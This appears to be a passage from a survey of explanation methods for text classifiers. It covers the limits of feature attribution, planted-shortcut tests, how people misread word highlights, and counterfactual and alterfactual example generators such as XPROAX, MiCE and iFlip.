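A method with good mathematical properties can still give the wrong idea of the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output for the explained input minus its average output over a baseline, which can be one reference input or a set of them. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. LIME need not be complete, so the theorem does not cover it.

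The theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and wants to know how the output responds to a change in one feature, for example whether it would rise or fall. The user applies some rule that turns scores into a verdict. The rule's sensitivity is how often it detects a behaviour that is present, and its specificity is how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. For every possible rule,

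specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, so no rule can guarantee more than guessing does.

In a model with one feature, completeness requires the feature's score to equal the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline. If these are 0.7 and 0.5, the score is +0.2, whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output. This is because the score depends on how the model behaves far from the input, which in a flexible model doesn't constrain how it behaves nearby.

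Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its present value and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to join any local behaviour to simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which is true of moderately sized neural networks.

The guarantee is about the worst model in the class, so it doesn't show that SHAP fails on a typical one. Two other results suggest that it may. For a very simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn at random, the sign of the score gave the wrong direction for a quarter to a half of the models. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, none of which contained text. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients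 and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

The theorem fits replacing a word more closely than deleting it. Bilodeau and colleagues extend their result only to features with more than a few possible values. Keeping or deleting a word gives only two, whereas "bland" could be replaced with any of thousands of other words. A SHAP score for "bland" is therefore a poor basis for predicting how the classifier would respond to "good" or "clean" in its place.

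*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) derives a more pessimistic result from different assumptions. It shows that a single group of correlated features is enough to make scores for individual features fail, even when the function is extremely simple. The paper also proves that scores for groups of features can succeed. Group scores suit phrases like "not good", where much of the effect comes from the two words together.

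Several routes remain open. All the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues tested recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly, and a gradient is reliable for a small enough change. Repeated queries work more generally. Suppose the output cannot change faster than L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ. Then n random queries detect it with probability

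1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a 92% chance for a single feature. The cost climbs steeply when features vary together: for ten of them, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%. For one word in a short review, the equivalent is to try a few replacements and read the outputs.

### Planted shortcuts

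Nobody knows in advance which words a neural network relies on, so Bastings and colleagues trained one to rely on tokens they had invented. They inserted these tokens, which occurred nowhere else in the data, into real texts and labelled each text according to its tokens. They added these examples to the original training data, making it 20% larger, and trained a classifier on the mixture. Two checks confirmed that the classifier used the tokens. It labelled at least 99.7% of new texts containing them correctly, while a classifier trained only on the original data labelled 50% correctly.

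In the simplest shortcut, one token determined the label. The harder ones needed two tokens. Either one token counted only when the other was present, or their order determined the label. Bastings and colleagues used short film-review sentences, full-length film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The table shows the lowest and highest share of each method's top places that went to markers across these datasets. LIME used 3,000 copies and the unknown-word symbol. Integrated gradients used the mask symbol as the baseline for BERT and the unknown-word symbol for the LSTM.

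| Method | BERT, one marker | BERT, two markers | LSTM, one marker | LSTM, two markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

LIME almost always finds the decisive word when there is only one, but when the label depends on two words, it often ranks an irrelevant word above one of them. The size of the gradient is the best choice for BERT, but on the LSTM it finds only about half the markers. Settings also matter. With the all-zeros baseline usually suggested for text, integrated gradients find no more markers in BERT than the gradient times the input does. These results give some reason to prefer the gradient's size in the "eastwood" case, where the classifier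 was also BERT, but they don't prove that the name mattered.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of the field, points out that planting a shortcut gives researchers controlled knowledge of what the model relied on, which words marked by people cannot give. The weakness of these tests is that the planted words always determine the label, which real shortcuts seldom do.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted milder shortcuts. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on film-review excerpts in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names occurred in 0.3% of the training excerpts. When the actor from the negative reviews replaced the original name in positive test reviews, accuracy fell from 84% to 54%. The opposite swap in negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%.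 Even an actor who appeared in 0.1% of the excerpts, with the expected label only 80% of the time, lowered accuracy by four points.

A name like this changes the predicted label of some reviews but not others, so its correct score would vary from review to review. Checking whether the name ranks first doesn't show whether its highlight is the right strength. Eshuijs and colleagues also traced the effect to a few attention heads, the components that move information between words. These heads push the model towards a label before it has processed the whole text. They used this finding to score words and found the method effective at detecting shortcuts, but it requires access to the model's internals.

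A highlight can also mislead when the important word is missing, because it has no place to show a deleted word. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found a related problem when they scored a language model's internal features, rather than words, using pairs of texts that differed by a known edit. The scores located sentiment that an edit had added with an AUROC of 0.79 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the AUROC was 0.52 for sentiment that an edit had removed. They did not test whether word scores behave the same way. They also argue that the size and direction of an effect need separate tests, and that agreement between methods is no substitute for changing something and observing the model.

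### Correct highlights, mistaken readers

Readers may misinterpret even a perfectly accurate importance score. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 review sentences with coloured words. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been "to the model" on a scale from 1 to 7, giving 7,500 ratings in total. The colours were random and no model was involved, so the researchers could separate the effect of a word's colour from the effect of the word itself.

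Colour had by far the largest effect on how important participants rated a word, as it should. But longer words also seemed more important than shorter ones with the same colour, up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word fills a larger coloured box. Words in long sentences got lower ratings. Strongly positive or negative words tended to get higher ratings, which suggests people mixed in their own opinion of what mattered. One participant gave a red full stop a 3, saying they were unsure why a full stop would be important. Participants also judged colours relative to the rest of the sentence, so a word's rating could change when only its neighbours' colours changed.

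Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and again with 60 people and real scores from integrated gradients. Word length distorted the ratings in all three studies. The effect of a word's positive or negative meaning was statistically significant only in the first, so it is less certain. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the word-length effect on Wikipedia sentences, with both random and SHAP scores, along with effects of capitalisation and of how late in the session a sentence appeared.

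When Schuff and colleagues replaced the coloured boxes with bar charts whose bars were equally wide, word length stopped affecting ratings, but most of the other effects remained. They also adjusted the colours to cancel the predicted errors, which removed the drift in ratings over a session but distorted the effect of word length in a new way.

A reader can also judge a word's importance correctly but misunderstand why it matters. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained logistic regression classifiers on Amazon reviews. The coefficients of these classifiers are the exact weights the model gives each word. The word "problems" counts towards a positive label because satisfied customers write "no more problems" and "without any problems". "Fit" counts towards a negative label because buyers mostly mention fit when a product doesn't fit.

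Qu and colleagues asked 300 people which sentiment such words predicted. The 50 who got no help were right half the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy improved when people saw a pie chart of the labels of reviews containing the word. But those who saw only the chart did not find it more helpful or trustworthy than having no aid, and they had trouble describing situations in which a reviewer would use the word that way. Combining the chart with example reviews or common phrases worked best. Since participants saw isolated words, the low unaided accuracy may overstate how much a highlight confuses people reading a full review, where they can see "no more" next to "problems".

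People can misunderstand why a highlighted word matters to a classifier even when they see it in the full text. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) used 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones written by crowdworkers. A logistic regression classifier learned to treat the city's name as a sign of a fake. Eight people then judged complete reviews with the classifier's label and its predictive words highlighted. The highlights confused all eight, who tried to work out why those words mattered. Their guesses were often inconsistent with one another. When they found no convincing reason, they ignored the highlights or settled on explanations not based on the classifier's behaviour. The study had only eight participants, all from one institution, so it cannot show how often this happens.

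Qu and colleagues think fake reviewers tend to give a hotel's full name, including the city. For hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles, the city's name is also a strong sign that a review is fake. Someone who concluded that the word "Chicago" itself is suspicious would have learned a rule that fails in other cities. The classifier learned such a rule too, and its F1 score was 0.88 on Chicago hotels but 0.70 on hotels in the other three cities.

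The eight participants also saw a version in which each highlighted word came with a sentence about the pattern behind it, such as naming hotels and places prominently. They began to compare these patterns with their own ideas about fake reviews, and most accepted some and rejected others. Large language models had written the sentences from the list of predictive words alone. Qu and colleagues tested the sentences against the reviews and treat them as hypotheses about the data that may not describe the classifier.

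## What do factual and counterfactual examples show, and how are they made?

An example reports the result of a single query, whereas a word score condenses many queries into one number. A reader can therefore take the example literally. It doesn't require fitting a surrogate or choosing a bandwidth, and anyone who can query the classifier can check the label. It is harder to decide how much to conclude from the example.

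### Reading the pairs

A counterfactual example proves that one particular change to one particular text flips the label. A factual example proves only that a particular change does not. Cai and colleagues print these variants of the dessert review, with the Yelp network's confidence for some of them:

| Variant | Words changed | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "the sides were very bland." | desserts → sides | negative |
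| "the desserts were very clean." | bland → clean | negative |
| "the desserts were very good." | bland → good | positive (0.91) |
| "the beers were very good." | desserts → beers, bland → good | positive (0.93) |
| "the rooms were very good." | desserts → rooms, bland → good | positive (0.56) |
| "the sausage were very good." | desserts → sausage, bland → good | negative |

"The desserts were very good." differs from the original in one word, so replacing "bland" with "good" must have flipped the prediction. The example doesn't show whether the network responded to the removal of "bland", the addition of "good", or both.

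The factual example "The sides were very bland" supports a much weaker claim. Replacing "desserts" with "sides" doesn't change the label, but this doesn't mean the network ignores nouns. The last four variants differ only in the noun, yet one is negative and another barely positive. A factual example also doesn't show changes in probability that are too small to change the label, so even "sides" may have had some effect.

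When several words change at once, a reader cannot tell from either kind of example which change was responsible. Someone who saw only "the beers were very good." could not tell whether the noun or the adjective flipped the label. The version that keeps "desserts" shows that changing the adjective is enough. The sausage sentence is more misleading. Two words changed and the label stayed the same, which suggests that neither word matters, but the adjective alone would have flipped the label and the new noun cancelled its effect.

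If a text differs from the original by k separate edits, there are 2ᵏ − 2 intermediate versions with some but not all of the edits, which is six for three edits and 1,022 for ten. XPROAX also lists "the deserts were also very tasty.", which has three edits, counting the misspelling. Querying the classifier on the six intermediate versions would show which edits, alone or together, are enough to flip the label.

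One example can refute a general rule about a classifier, but no number of agreeing examples can prove the rule for all reviews. The sausage sentence refutes the rule "this network labels anything very good as positive". An example from another explainer, XPROB, shows that "bland" does not guarantee a negative label either, because the network labels "the desserts are very delicious too bland." positive.

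A striking example is easy to overinterpret. Cai and colleagues (2024) explain why BERT labels the Amazon title "excellent sta for beginning french students." positive. One counterfactual praises the item as a reference "but" calls it bad for beginners, and BERT labels it negative. They take this as a sign that BERT understands contrasts. However, BERT also labels "excellent sta for good beginning weak finish" negative, and that title contains no "but", so "bad" and "weak" may just outweigh "excellent". A better test would be to swap "excellent" and "bad" around the "but", so that the title ends in praise. This would take one query.

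All of these readings hold whatever method produced the example, because the classifier supplies the label. The generator determines which of the many true pairs a reader sees.

### XSPELLS: random points and a decision tree

XSPELLS, the method of Lampridis and colleagues, uses a variational autoencoder, which encodes a text as a few hundred numbers. These numbers are the text's coordinates in a "latent space". With an ordinary autoencoder, some regions of this space can decode to no sensible text. Variational training spreads the texts out to fill these gaps, so a randomly chosen point should decode to a readable sentence.

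To explain a decision, XSPELLS encodes the text as a point in the latent space and draws random points from that space. In the published settings, it draws 600 and keeps the 200 closest to the text's point. It decodes these into sentences and queries the classifier on each one. If one label makes up less than 40% of the results, XSPELLS can add artificial points for that label so that the next step has enough points for both labels.

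XSPELLS then fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests such as whether a point's twelfth coordinate exceeds 0.3. The tests lead each point to one of the tree's endpoints, called leaves. XSPELLS picks factual examples from the points that share a leaf and a label with the explained text, starting with the closest. For counterfactual examples, it picks close points outside that leaf with a different label. By default, it picks five of each.

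The tree's tests use coordinates that have no meaning in words, so XSPELLS shows the reader only the decoded sentences. The tree treats two texts in the same leaf alike, but the classifier may have labelled them for different reasons.

Close texts are also hard to find by random sampling in a space with hundreds of dimensions. For the dessert review, one of the factual examples from XSPELLS is "the carrot was a average.", which shares so little with the original that comparing the two doesn't isolate which features matter to the classifier.

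### XPROAX: moving in from the other class

XPROAX replaces both the autoencoder and the random search. Cai and colleagues wanted a generator that reproduces a text accurately after encoding it, because otherwise the search would explore the area around a different text. They also wanted it to give similar texts nearby coordinates. They argue that variational training sacrifices some reconstruction accuracy. They instead use a denoising autoencoder called DAAE, which learns to restore original texts from damaged copies. This training encourages it to place similar texts close together.

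The search begins with real reviews from the other class and works towards the explained text. In the 2023 version it goes as follows:

1. Label a corpus of 20,000 real texts with the classifier. Among those with the other label, take the 20 closest to the explained text in latent space as "landmarks".
2. Draw two landmarks at random, place evenly spaced points on the line between them, and decode and label each point. Keep those that still have the other label.
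3. Draw a line from each kept point to the explained text, place points along it, and decode and label these too. Store them all as candidates.
4. Save the closest counterfactual from step 3 as a new landmark. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 20 new landmarks.
5. Start another round from the new landmarks. Stop when successive rounds find no closer counterfactual, or after a fixed number of rounds. Then remove duplicates and keep the closest candidates of each label, up to 400 texts in total.

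The points between p and q have the coordinates

zᵢ = z_p + i · (z_q − z_p)/(s + 1), for i = 0, 1, …, s

with s = 10 in the experiments. (Cai and colleagues print the difference the other way round, which would lead away from q.) Each line therefore supplies 11 points, counting its starting point. One round draws 20 pairs of landmarks, and each pair needs 11 queries in the first stage and up to 121 in the second, so a round can take about 2,600 queries.

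Step 2 adds variety by mixing features of two different counterfactuals. Step 3 adds closeness and produces texts on both sides of the point where the label changes. However, a small move in latent space can change several words at once. Two neighbouring points may decode to the same sentence or to sentences with different subjects, so the method does not guarantee the one-word differences that make an example easy to read.

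### XPROB: the same idea without a neural generator

A neural generator is a black box, and its choices affect the explanation. XPROB, which Cai and colleagues introduced in 2023 and extended in 2024, uses word counts instead. It takes the 80 real texts with the other label whose TF-IDF values are closest to those of the explained text. It then puts the explained text's words into these "prototypes" one at a time.

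For each word w and each prototype, XPROB looks for the best place to put the word. It may insert w between two neighbouring words or use it to replace a run of words. If the word before the new one is at position i and the word after it is at position j, XPROB picks the positions with the highest value of

P_before(w) · P_after(w) / e^(j − i)

Among corpus texts that contain the word at i, P_before(w) is the share in which w directly follows that word. Among texts that contain the word at j, P_after(w) is the share in which w directly precedes it. Dividing by e^(j − i) favours small edits, because each additional word replaced divides the score by about 2.7. Without this division, XPROB would tend to replace entire texts, because it adds start and end markers to every text, which makes them look like suitable neighbours for any word.

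Suppose a prototype is "the fries were very good." and the word to add is "desserts". Inserting it between "very" and "good" would replace no words, but few reviews contain "very desserts". Replacing "fries" changes only one word and creates the common sequences "the desserts" and "desserts were", so XPROB would probably choose this edit, giving "the desserts were very good." In the next round, "bland" might replace "good", and the text would then match the original. XPROB collects the texts from every round and labels them with the classifier.

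If a pair of words never occurs in the corpus, XPROB uses a tiny value in place of zero. It skips an edit when w has never occurred next to either neighbour. Every step follows explicit rules that a person can retrace, and leaving out the neural network saves time. Cai and colleagues report about 0.8 seconds per Yelp review, compared with 4.5 for XPROAX. However, XPROB can produce ungrammatical sentences, such as "desserts were the very bland," because in the experiments it checked just one word on each side.

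### Choosing five examples from hundreds

The closest texts often repeat one another. Cai and colleagues adapted ABELE, an explainer for image classifiers, to text, and for the dessert review four of its five counterfactual examples were the same sentence, "the desserts were very good either." XPROAX and XPROB avoid this by adding examples one at a time. In the 2024 version, each new example is the candidate x′ with the highest value of

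λ · (1 − d(x′, x)) + (1 − λ) · average over e in E of d(x′ − x, e − x)

Here x is the text being explained, E is the set of examples chosen so far, and d is the cosine distance between texts written as lists of numbers, one for each word. The first part is higher for candidates closer to x. The second is higher for candidates that change x differently from the examples already chosen. It compares the changes x′ − x and e − x because the texts themselves are all similar. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to closeness.

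Suppose the set already contains "the desserts were very good." and two candidates are left, both with a positive label. With simple word counts, the two parts come to:

| Candidate | Closeness | Difference from the example already chosen |
|---|---|---|
| "the desserts were very very good." | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| "the desserts were tasty." | 0.67 | 0.59 |

If only closeness counted, the near-repetition would win. With λ = 0.5, the totals are 0.49 and 0.63, so the "tasty" sentence wins, as it does for any λ below about 0.77. In the 2021 paper, λ was the weight on diversity, so comparing settings requires checking which version they come from.

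Diversity helps a reader see what the examples have in common. If "bland" stays in many varied factual examples and is missing from most counterfactual ones, the network probably depends on it for this prediction. But a more diverse set contains texts with more edits, which are each harder to interpret alone.

### Searching for the smallest edit

XPROAX and XPROB look for texts near the original without trying to find the smallest edit. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, made small edits the goal. They start from the observation that people usually explain why one thing happened rather than another. Suppose someone asks where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use, and the answer is "the drawer". The reason it is not "on the bed" is that the pillow case is not in use, while the reason it is not "in the laundry hamper"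 is that the pillow case is clean. For a classifier with several labels, the useful counterfactual likewise depends on which label the reader expected.

MiCE first trains an editor, a version of the language model T5, to fill gaps in a text so that the text matches a given label. In training, the gaps replace the words with the largest gradients in the classifier. To explain a decision, MiCE blanks out part of the text, gives the editor the opposite label, and generates 15 ways to fill the gaps. It uses binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values, to look for the smallest share of the text, up to 55%, that it can blank out and still flip the label. If no edit flips the label, MiCE continues from the three most promising edits, for at most three rounds. Like integrated gradients, MiCE needs the classifier's gradients, so it can't explain a black box.

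Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on classifiers based on RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT. They measured edit size as the number of words inserted, deleted or substituted, divided by the length of the original. They measured fluency by comparing how well a language model predicts the edited text and the original, where a score of 1 means it predicts both equally well.

| Task | Flip rate | Edit size | Fluency |
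|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB), two labels | 100% | 17.3% | 0.98 |
| Newsgroup posts, six topics | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.97 |
| Reading comprehension (RACE), multiple choice | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.98 |

Finding an edit that flips the label is easier than finding a minimal one. An untrained editor also flipped 99.5% of the film reviews, but it changed 36% of the text. Even the trained editor's 17% comes to about 40 words in a typical review of around 230 tokens. An edit of that size has about a trillion partial versions, and a much smaller one might also flip the label. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this. They would like to call an edit minimal only if no part of it flips the label by itself, but they consider the search too computationally demanding.

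Very small edits can reveal what a classifier relies on. In one favourable film review, MiCE changed only the rating at the end, from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier's label became negative although the rest of the review was full of praise. To see whether the classifier relied on ratings more generally, Ross and colleagues examined 902 edits that each changed at most 5% of a text. Ratings such as 10/10, 8/10 and 7/10 were among the words that MiCE removed unusually often to obtain a negative label, so the reliance on ratings was not confined to one review.

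There may also be several ways to flip the classifier's label for the same text, and a counterfactual shows only one of them. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits to 76 reviews with edits by people who had been asked to reverse each review's meaning. Both kinds of edit flipped the label and were similar in size (15% of the text for people, 18% for MiCE), but MiCE changed only 30% of the words that people had changed.

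Polyjuice (2021) writes edited texts without using the classifier. According to Madsen and colleagues, it was made by training GPT-2 on existing pairs of original and edited texts. A user can request a type of edit, and *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight of them, including negation, deletion and changing a quantifier. The user can also mark where the edit should go, as *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) did with words that refer to sensitive attributes. The classifier is used only afterwards, to select the edits that change its output most.

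Madsen and colleagues doubt whether this fully counts as an explanation of the classifier, because the classifier plays no part in the writing. The objection matters little for a single pair that flips the prediction, since the flip is real however the text was written. It matters more when Polyjuice finds no flip, because its edits may have missed the words this classifier depends on. *TIGTEC* (2023) also points out that Polyjuice needs ready-made pairs to learn from, which many classification tasks lack.

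### Counterfactuals written by large language models

Large language models (LLMs) removed the need for such training pairs. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual* (2024) proposed FIZLE, which asks an LLM to rewrite a text so that another classifier will change its label. *FitCF* (2025) also gives the LLM a list of important words from an attribution method, checks which rewrites flip the label, and uses the successful ones as demonstrations in later prompts.

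*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) gives the LLM repeated attempts to flip the classifier's label and stops as soon as one succeeds. After each failed attempt, the LLM revises its text using feedback, which can be the classifier's confidence, a list of important words, or a written critique from the LLM itself.

The table compares four methods that used Llama 3.3-70B, an open model, to write counterfactuals for BERT classifiers. CGG points out important words in its prompt, while Causal What-Ifs has the LLM revise its own work without outside feedback. The *iFlip* row is the version with written critiques. Similarity is the cosine between numerical representations of the two texts' meanings. Lower perplexity, here computed with GPT-2, suggests more fluent text.

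| Method | IMDb: flip rate | Similarity | Perplexity | AG News: flip rate | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 92.4% | 0.87 | 35 | 41.6% | 0.71 | 57 |
| CGG | 88.7% | 0.87 | 53 | 52.6% | 0.69 | 122 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92.2% | 0.79 | 32 | 63.6% | 0.46 | 44 |
| *iFlip* | 99.6% | 0.90 | 37 | 90.0% | 0.53 | 64 |

On film reviews, *iFlip* comes close to MiCE's flip rate without using gradients, although the two teams explained different classifiers and measured similarity to the original text differently. News topics are harder because turning a sports report into a business report means changing what it is about. The low similarity suggests that many successful rewrites are nearly new articles. On SNLI, where the model classifies how two sentences relate logically, *iFlip* flipped only 57% of the labels when it edited the first sentence and 68% when it edited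 the second.

Most of the gain seems to come from trying repeatedly and stopping in time. With the smaller model OLMo2-7B on AG News, FIZLE's single attempt succeeded 31% of the time, while repeated attempts without feedback succeeded 74% of the time. Feedback naming random words as important raised the rate to 79%, and naming SHAP's top words raised it to 80%. With LIME's top words it was 73%, slightly worse than no feedback. Wang and colleagues suspect that LLMs often rephrase whole sentences instead of changing the listed words. The lists still helped somewhat, since naming the most important words led to 11% fewer edits than naming the least important ones.

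The rephrasing is a problem for anyone reading the result as an explanation. A sentence with the same meaning but entirely different words can have a high similarity score, and then the reader can't tell which change mattered. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) therefore measures closeness in two ways, by meaning and by

1 − (edit distance between the texts) / (length of the longer text)

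It also cautions that a "minimal" counterfactual in this sense preserves much of the original, but a smaller change may exist.

Training also involves a trade-off between a high flip rate and small edits. *Macro* (2026) trains language models to write counterfactuals in several languages and rewards them for flipping labels and for keeping edits small. Without the reward for small edits, the models flipped more labels but made larger changes. A method can therefore raise its flip rate by writing counterfactuals that explain less, so each measure is hard to interpret without the other.

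People seem to prefer smaller changes. When Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025) had experts and non-experts judge counterfactuals for classifiers of central bank communications, both groups favoured methods that changed little. The researchers also found that the methods may not handle the specialised vocabulary well enough to produce plausible texts. Wang and colleagues asked three people to rate counterfactuals for ten news articles, and *iFlip* scored 5.1 out of 6 for overall satisfaction, compared with 2.9 for FIZLE. Three raters are very few, and they judged how good the explanations seemed rather than predicting what the classifier would do.

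An LLM that acts as the classifier can also write counterfactuals for its own decisions, but until they are checked, they are only the model's predictions that the edits would change its label. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) stresses that the flip needs checking in a fresh conversation, where the model can't see its earlier answer.

### Changing what should not matter

Sometimes a reader wants to know what a classifier ignores. A social network, for instance, may need to show that its toxicity filter treats comments about men and women alike. Counterfactual examples are poorly suited to this because they mostly change words that affect the prediction. An ordinary factual example helps a little, but it may differ only trivially from the original.

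Nguyen, Michels and colleagues (2025), in *NOMATTERXAI*, generate "alterfactual" examples, which change the text as much as possible while the output stays almost the same. They illustrate the idea with a loan. A counterfactual explanation would be that an income $1,000 lower would have meant a refusal. An alterfactual one would be that, at the current income, the applicant would get the loan whatever their race. For text, their aim is to

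maximise d(x, x*) subject to b(x*) = b(x) and |f(x) − f(x*)| ≤ 0.05

where x* is the altered text, b gives the label and f its probability. The altered text must also stay similar in context to the original, and each new word must belong to the same field of meaning as the word it replaces, as "democrats" does with "republicans".

The program deletes each word in turn to see how far the probability drops. Starting with the words that matter least, it looks up an opposite for each one, either in ConceptNet, a database of relations between words, or by asking ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo). It keeps a replacement only if the output and the context stay within their limits. These are the results for BERT when the program could replace several words:

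| Dataset | Success with ConceptNet | Similarity | Success with ChatGPT | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | 79% | 0.87 | 69% | 0.89 |
| Hate speech | 92% | 0.84 | 79% | 0.88 |
| Toxic comments | 90% | 0.88 | 83% | 0.90 |
| Emotions | 95% | 0.86 | 90% | 0.84 |

"Success", which Nguyen and colleagues call fidelity, is the share of texts for which the program found an alterfactual example. The probability shifted by about 0.7 percentage points on average, well within the limit of five. An older approach that deletes unimportant words succeeded more often but left less natural text.

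An alterfactual example is more informative than an ordinary factual one because it limits the change in probability as well as keeping the label. But the program chooses words that it has already found to be unimportant and discards replacements that move the output, so one successful example is weak evidence that the classifier ignores gender. The success rate over many texts is more useful, if the program may change only gender words. Nguyen and colleagues compared this rate with a separate measure of gender bias across classifiers and found a correlation of −0.74, meaning that swaps tended to succeed less often on more biased classifiers.

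They also tested whether people could use such results. Participants compared two classifiers at a time and chose the one less biased about gender. The 120 people who remained after exclusions did significantly better than chance on all three pairs. For each classifier, they read only one sentence reporting how often its decisions stayed the same across 500 comments after the gender words changed, so they did not have to interpret any altered texts. The study shows that people can use a summary of many alterfactual examples, but it did not test what they would conclude from a single example.

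## When do examples give the wrong idea of the model?

Every example shows something true, but it can still mislead readers because of how the method chose it or what they conclude from it. Further queries to the classifier can show which of several changes flipped a label and reveal when a language model has wrongly predicted its own behaviour. They can't make an irrelevant example relevant or show whether a label is right.

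### Examples that depend on the generator

XPROAX can only show sentences that its autoencoder can generate. In a 2024 test of how much this matters, Cai and colleagues trained the autoencoder in two ways and kept everything else the same, including its network structure. One version was the usual denoising autoencoder (DAAE), and the other was a variational autoencoder (VAE), the type XSPELLS normally uses. The classifier was an LSTM network that labels Amazon review titles.

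To judge each explanation, they masked the words it scored as supporting the label, inserted words it scored as opposing the label, and measured how far the classifier's confidence dropped. A better explanation should produce a larger drop. The table also gives the reconstruction loss that Cai and colleagues published in 2023, which is lower when the autoencoder reproduces a text more accurately.

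| Numbers per text in the latent space | Confidence drop, DAAE | Confidence drop, VAE | Reconstruction loss, DAAE | Reconstruction loss, VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.464 | 0.329 | 11.8 | 25.2 |
| 64 | 0.528 | 0.268 | 5.5 | 25.7 |
| 96 | 0.557 | 0.296 | 4.2 | 27.0 |
| 128 | 0.567 | 0.332 | 3.9 | 27.8 |

At the usual size of 128, the drop fell from 0.567 to 0.332. LIME's drop was 0.343 on the same classifier, so the new training objective eliminated XPROAX's advantage over LIME.

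The network labels the title "stay the hell away from this book" negative with a confidence of 0.86. With the DAAE, the factual examples include "stay the hell away for this book", and the counterfactual ones include "enjoy the movie away from this book". With the VAE, the factual examples include "where s roy with the rest?", and the counterfactual ones include "where s roy with my mind". The VAE reproduces texts so poorly that the search ended up around a different text. The network does label the first sentence about Roy negative and the second positive, but those labels don't help explain why it labelled the title negative.

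The confidence drop tests the word scores that XPROAX computes from the generated texts, so it is only indirect evidence about the examples. This VAE was also unusually bad at reproducing texts, and a better one might harm the explanations less. Still, the explanations became much worse even though the classifier stayed the same.

One way to check for this problem is to encode the explained text, decode the result unchanged, and see whether the same text comes back. Querying the classifier again would not reveal the problem, because it would return the same labels. XPROB has no autoencoder, but it depends on its collection of real texts. Its confidence drop on the same network was 0.582 with 20,000 texts and 0.478 with 2,000.

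### Distant examples and duplicates

A good generator does not help much if the search is poor. In the comparisons by Cai and colleagues, XSPELLS used the same DAAE as XPROAX, yet its counterfactual examples for "the desserts were very bland." include "great hotel at this." and "they had the certain menu." The first shares no words with the review, and the second shares only "the". A reader would already expect the network to label praise for a hotel positive, and still doesn't know what in the dessert review affected its label.

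ABELE, the adapted image explainer, has the opposite fault. Its genetic algorithm repeatedly keeps the best candidates and recombines them, which can leave them nearly identical. For the dessert review, all five factual examples are exact copies of the review, and the five counterfactual examples are nearly identical, adding only two new texts. For "i love this story", ABELE's output has both faults: it lists "the best cd s classic classics! the beautiful" five times as a factual example.

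Repeated examples make the evidence look stronger than it is. Five copies of one sentence with the same label amount to a single observation. Near-copies are harder to spot. XPROB's factual examples for "i love this story" include "this story i love" and "love this story i", which mostly rearrange the original words. The classifier is a random forest that uses TF-IDF values, which normally ignore word order, so the rearranged versions were very unlikely to get a different label.

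### Several changes at once

One of XPROAX's counterfactual examples for "i love this story" is "i own this guitar", which the random forest labels negative. Both the verb and the noun have changed. Undoing one change at a time separates their effects:

| Text | Changes that remain | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "i own this guitar" | verb and noun | negative |
| "i love this guitar" | noun | positive |
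| "i own this story" | verb | needs a query |
| "i love this story" | none | positive |

Cai and colleagues include the second text among their factual examples, and it shows that the new noun alone doesn't flip the label. If the classifier labeled "i own this story" negative, the new verb would be enough to flip the label. If it labeled that text positive, the flip would require both changes.

The same check works for longer edits. A user can undo one change at a time, query the classifier after each, and restore the change if the original label returns. The user repeats this until no remaining change can be undone without losing the flip. For ten changes, this takes at most 55 queries, compared with 1,022 for testing all the partial versions. The changes that remain can depend on the order in which they were tested, and a different set that also flips the label might be smaller.

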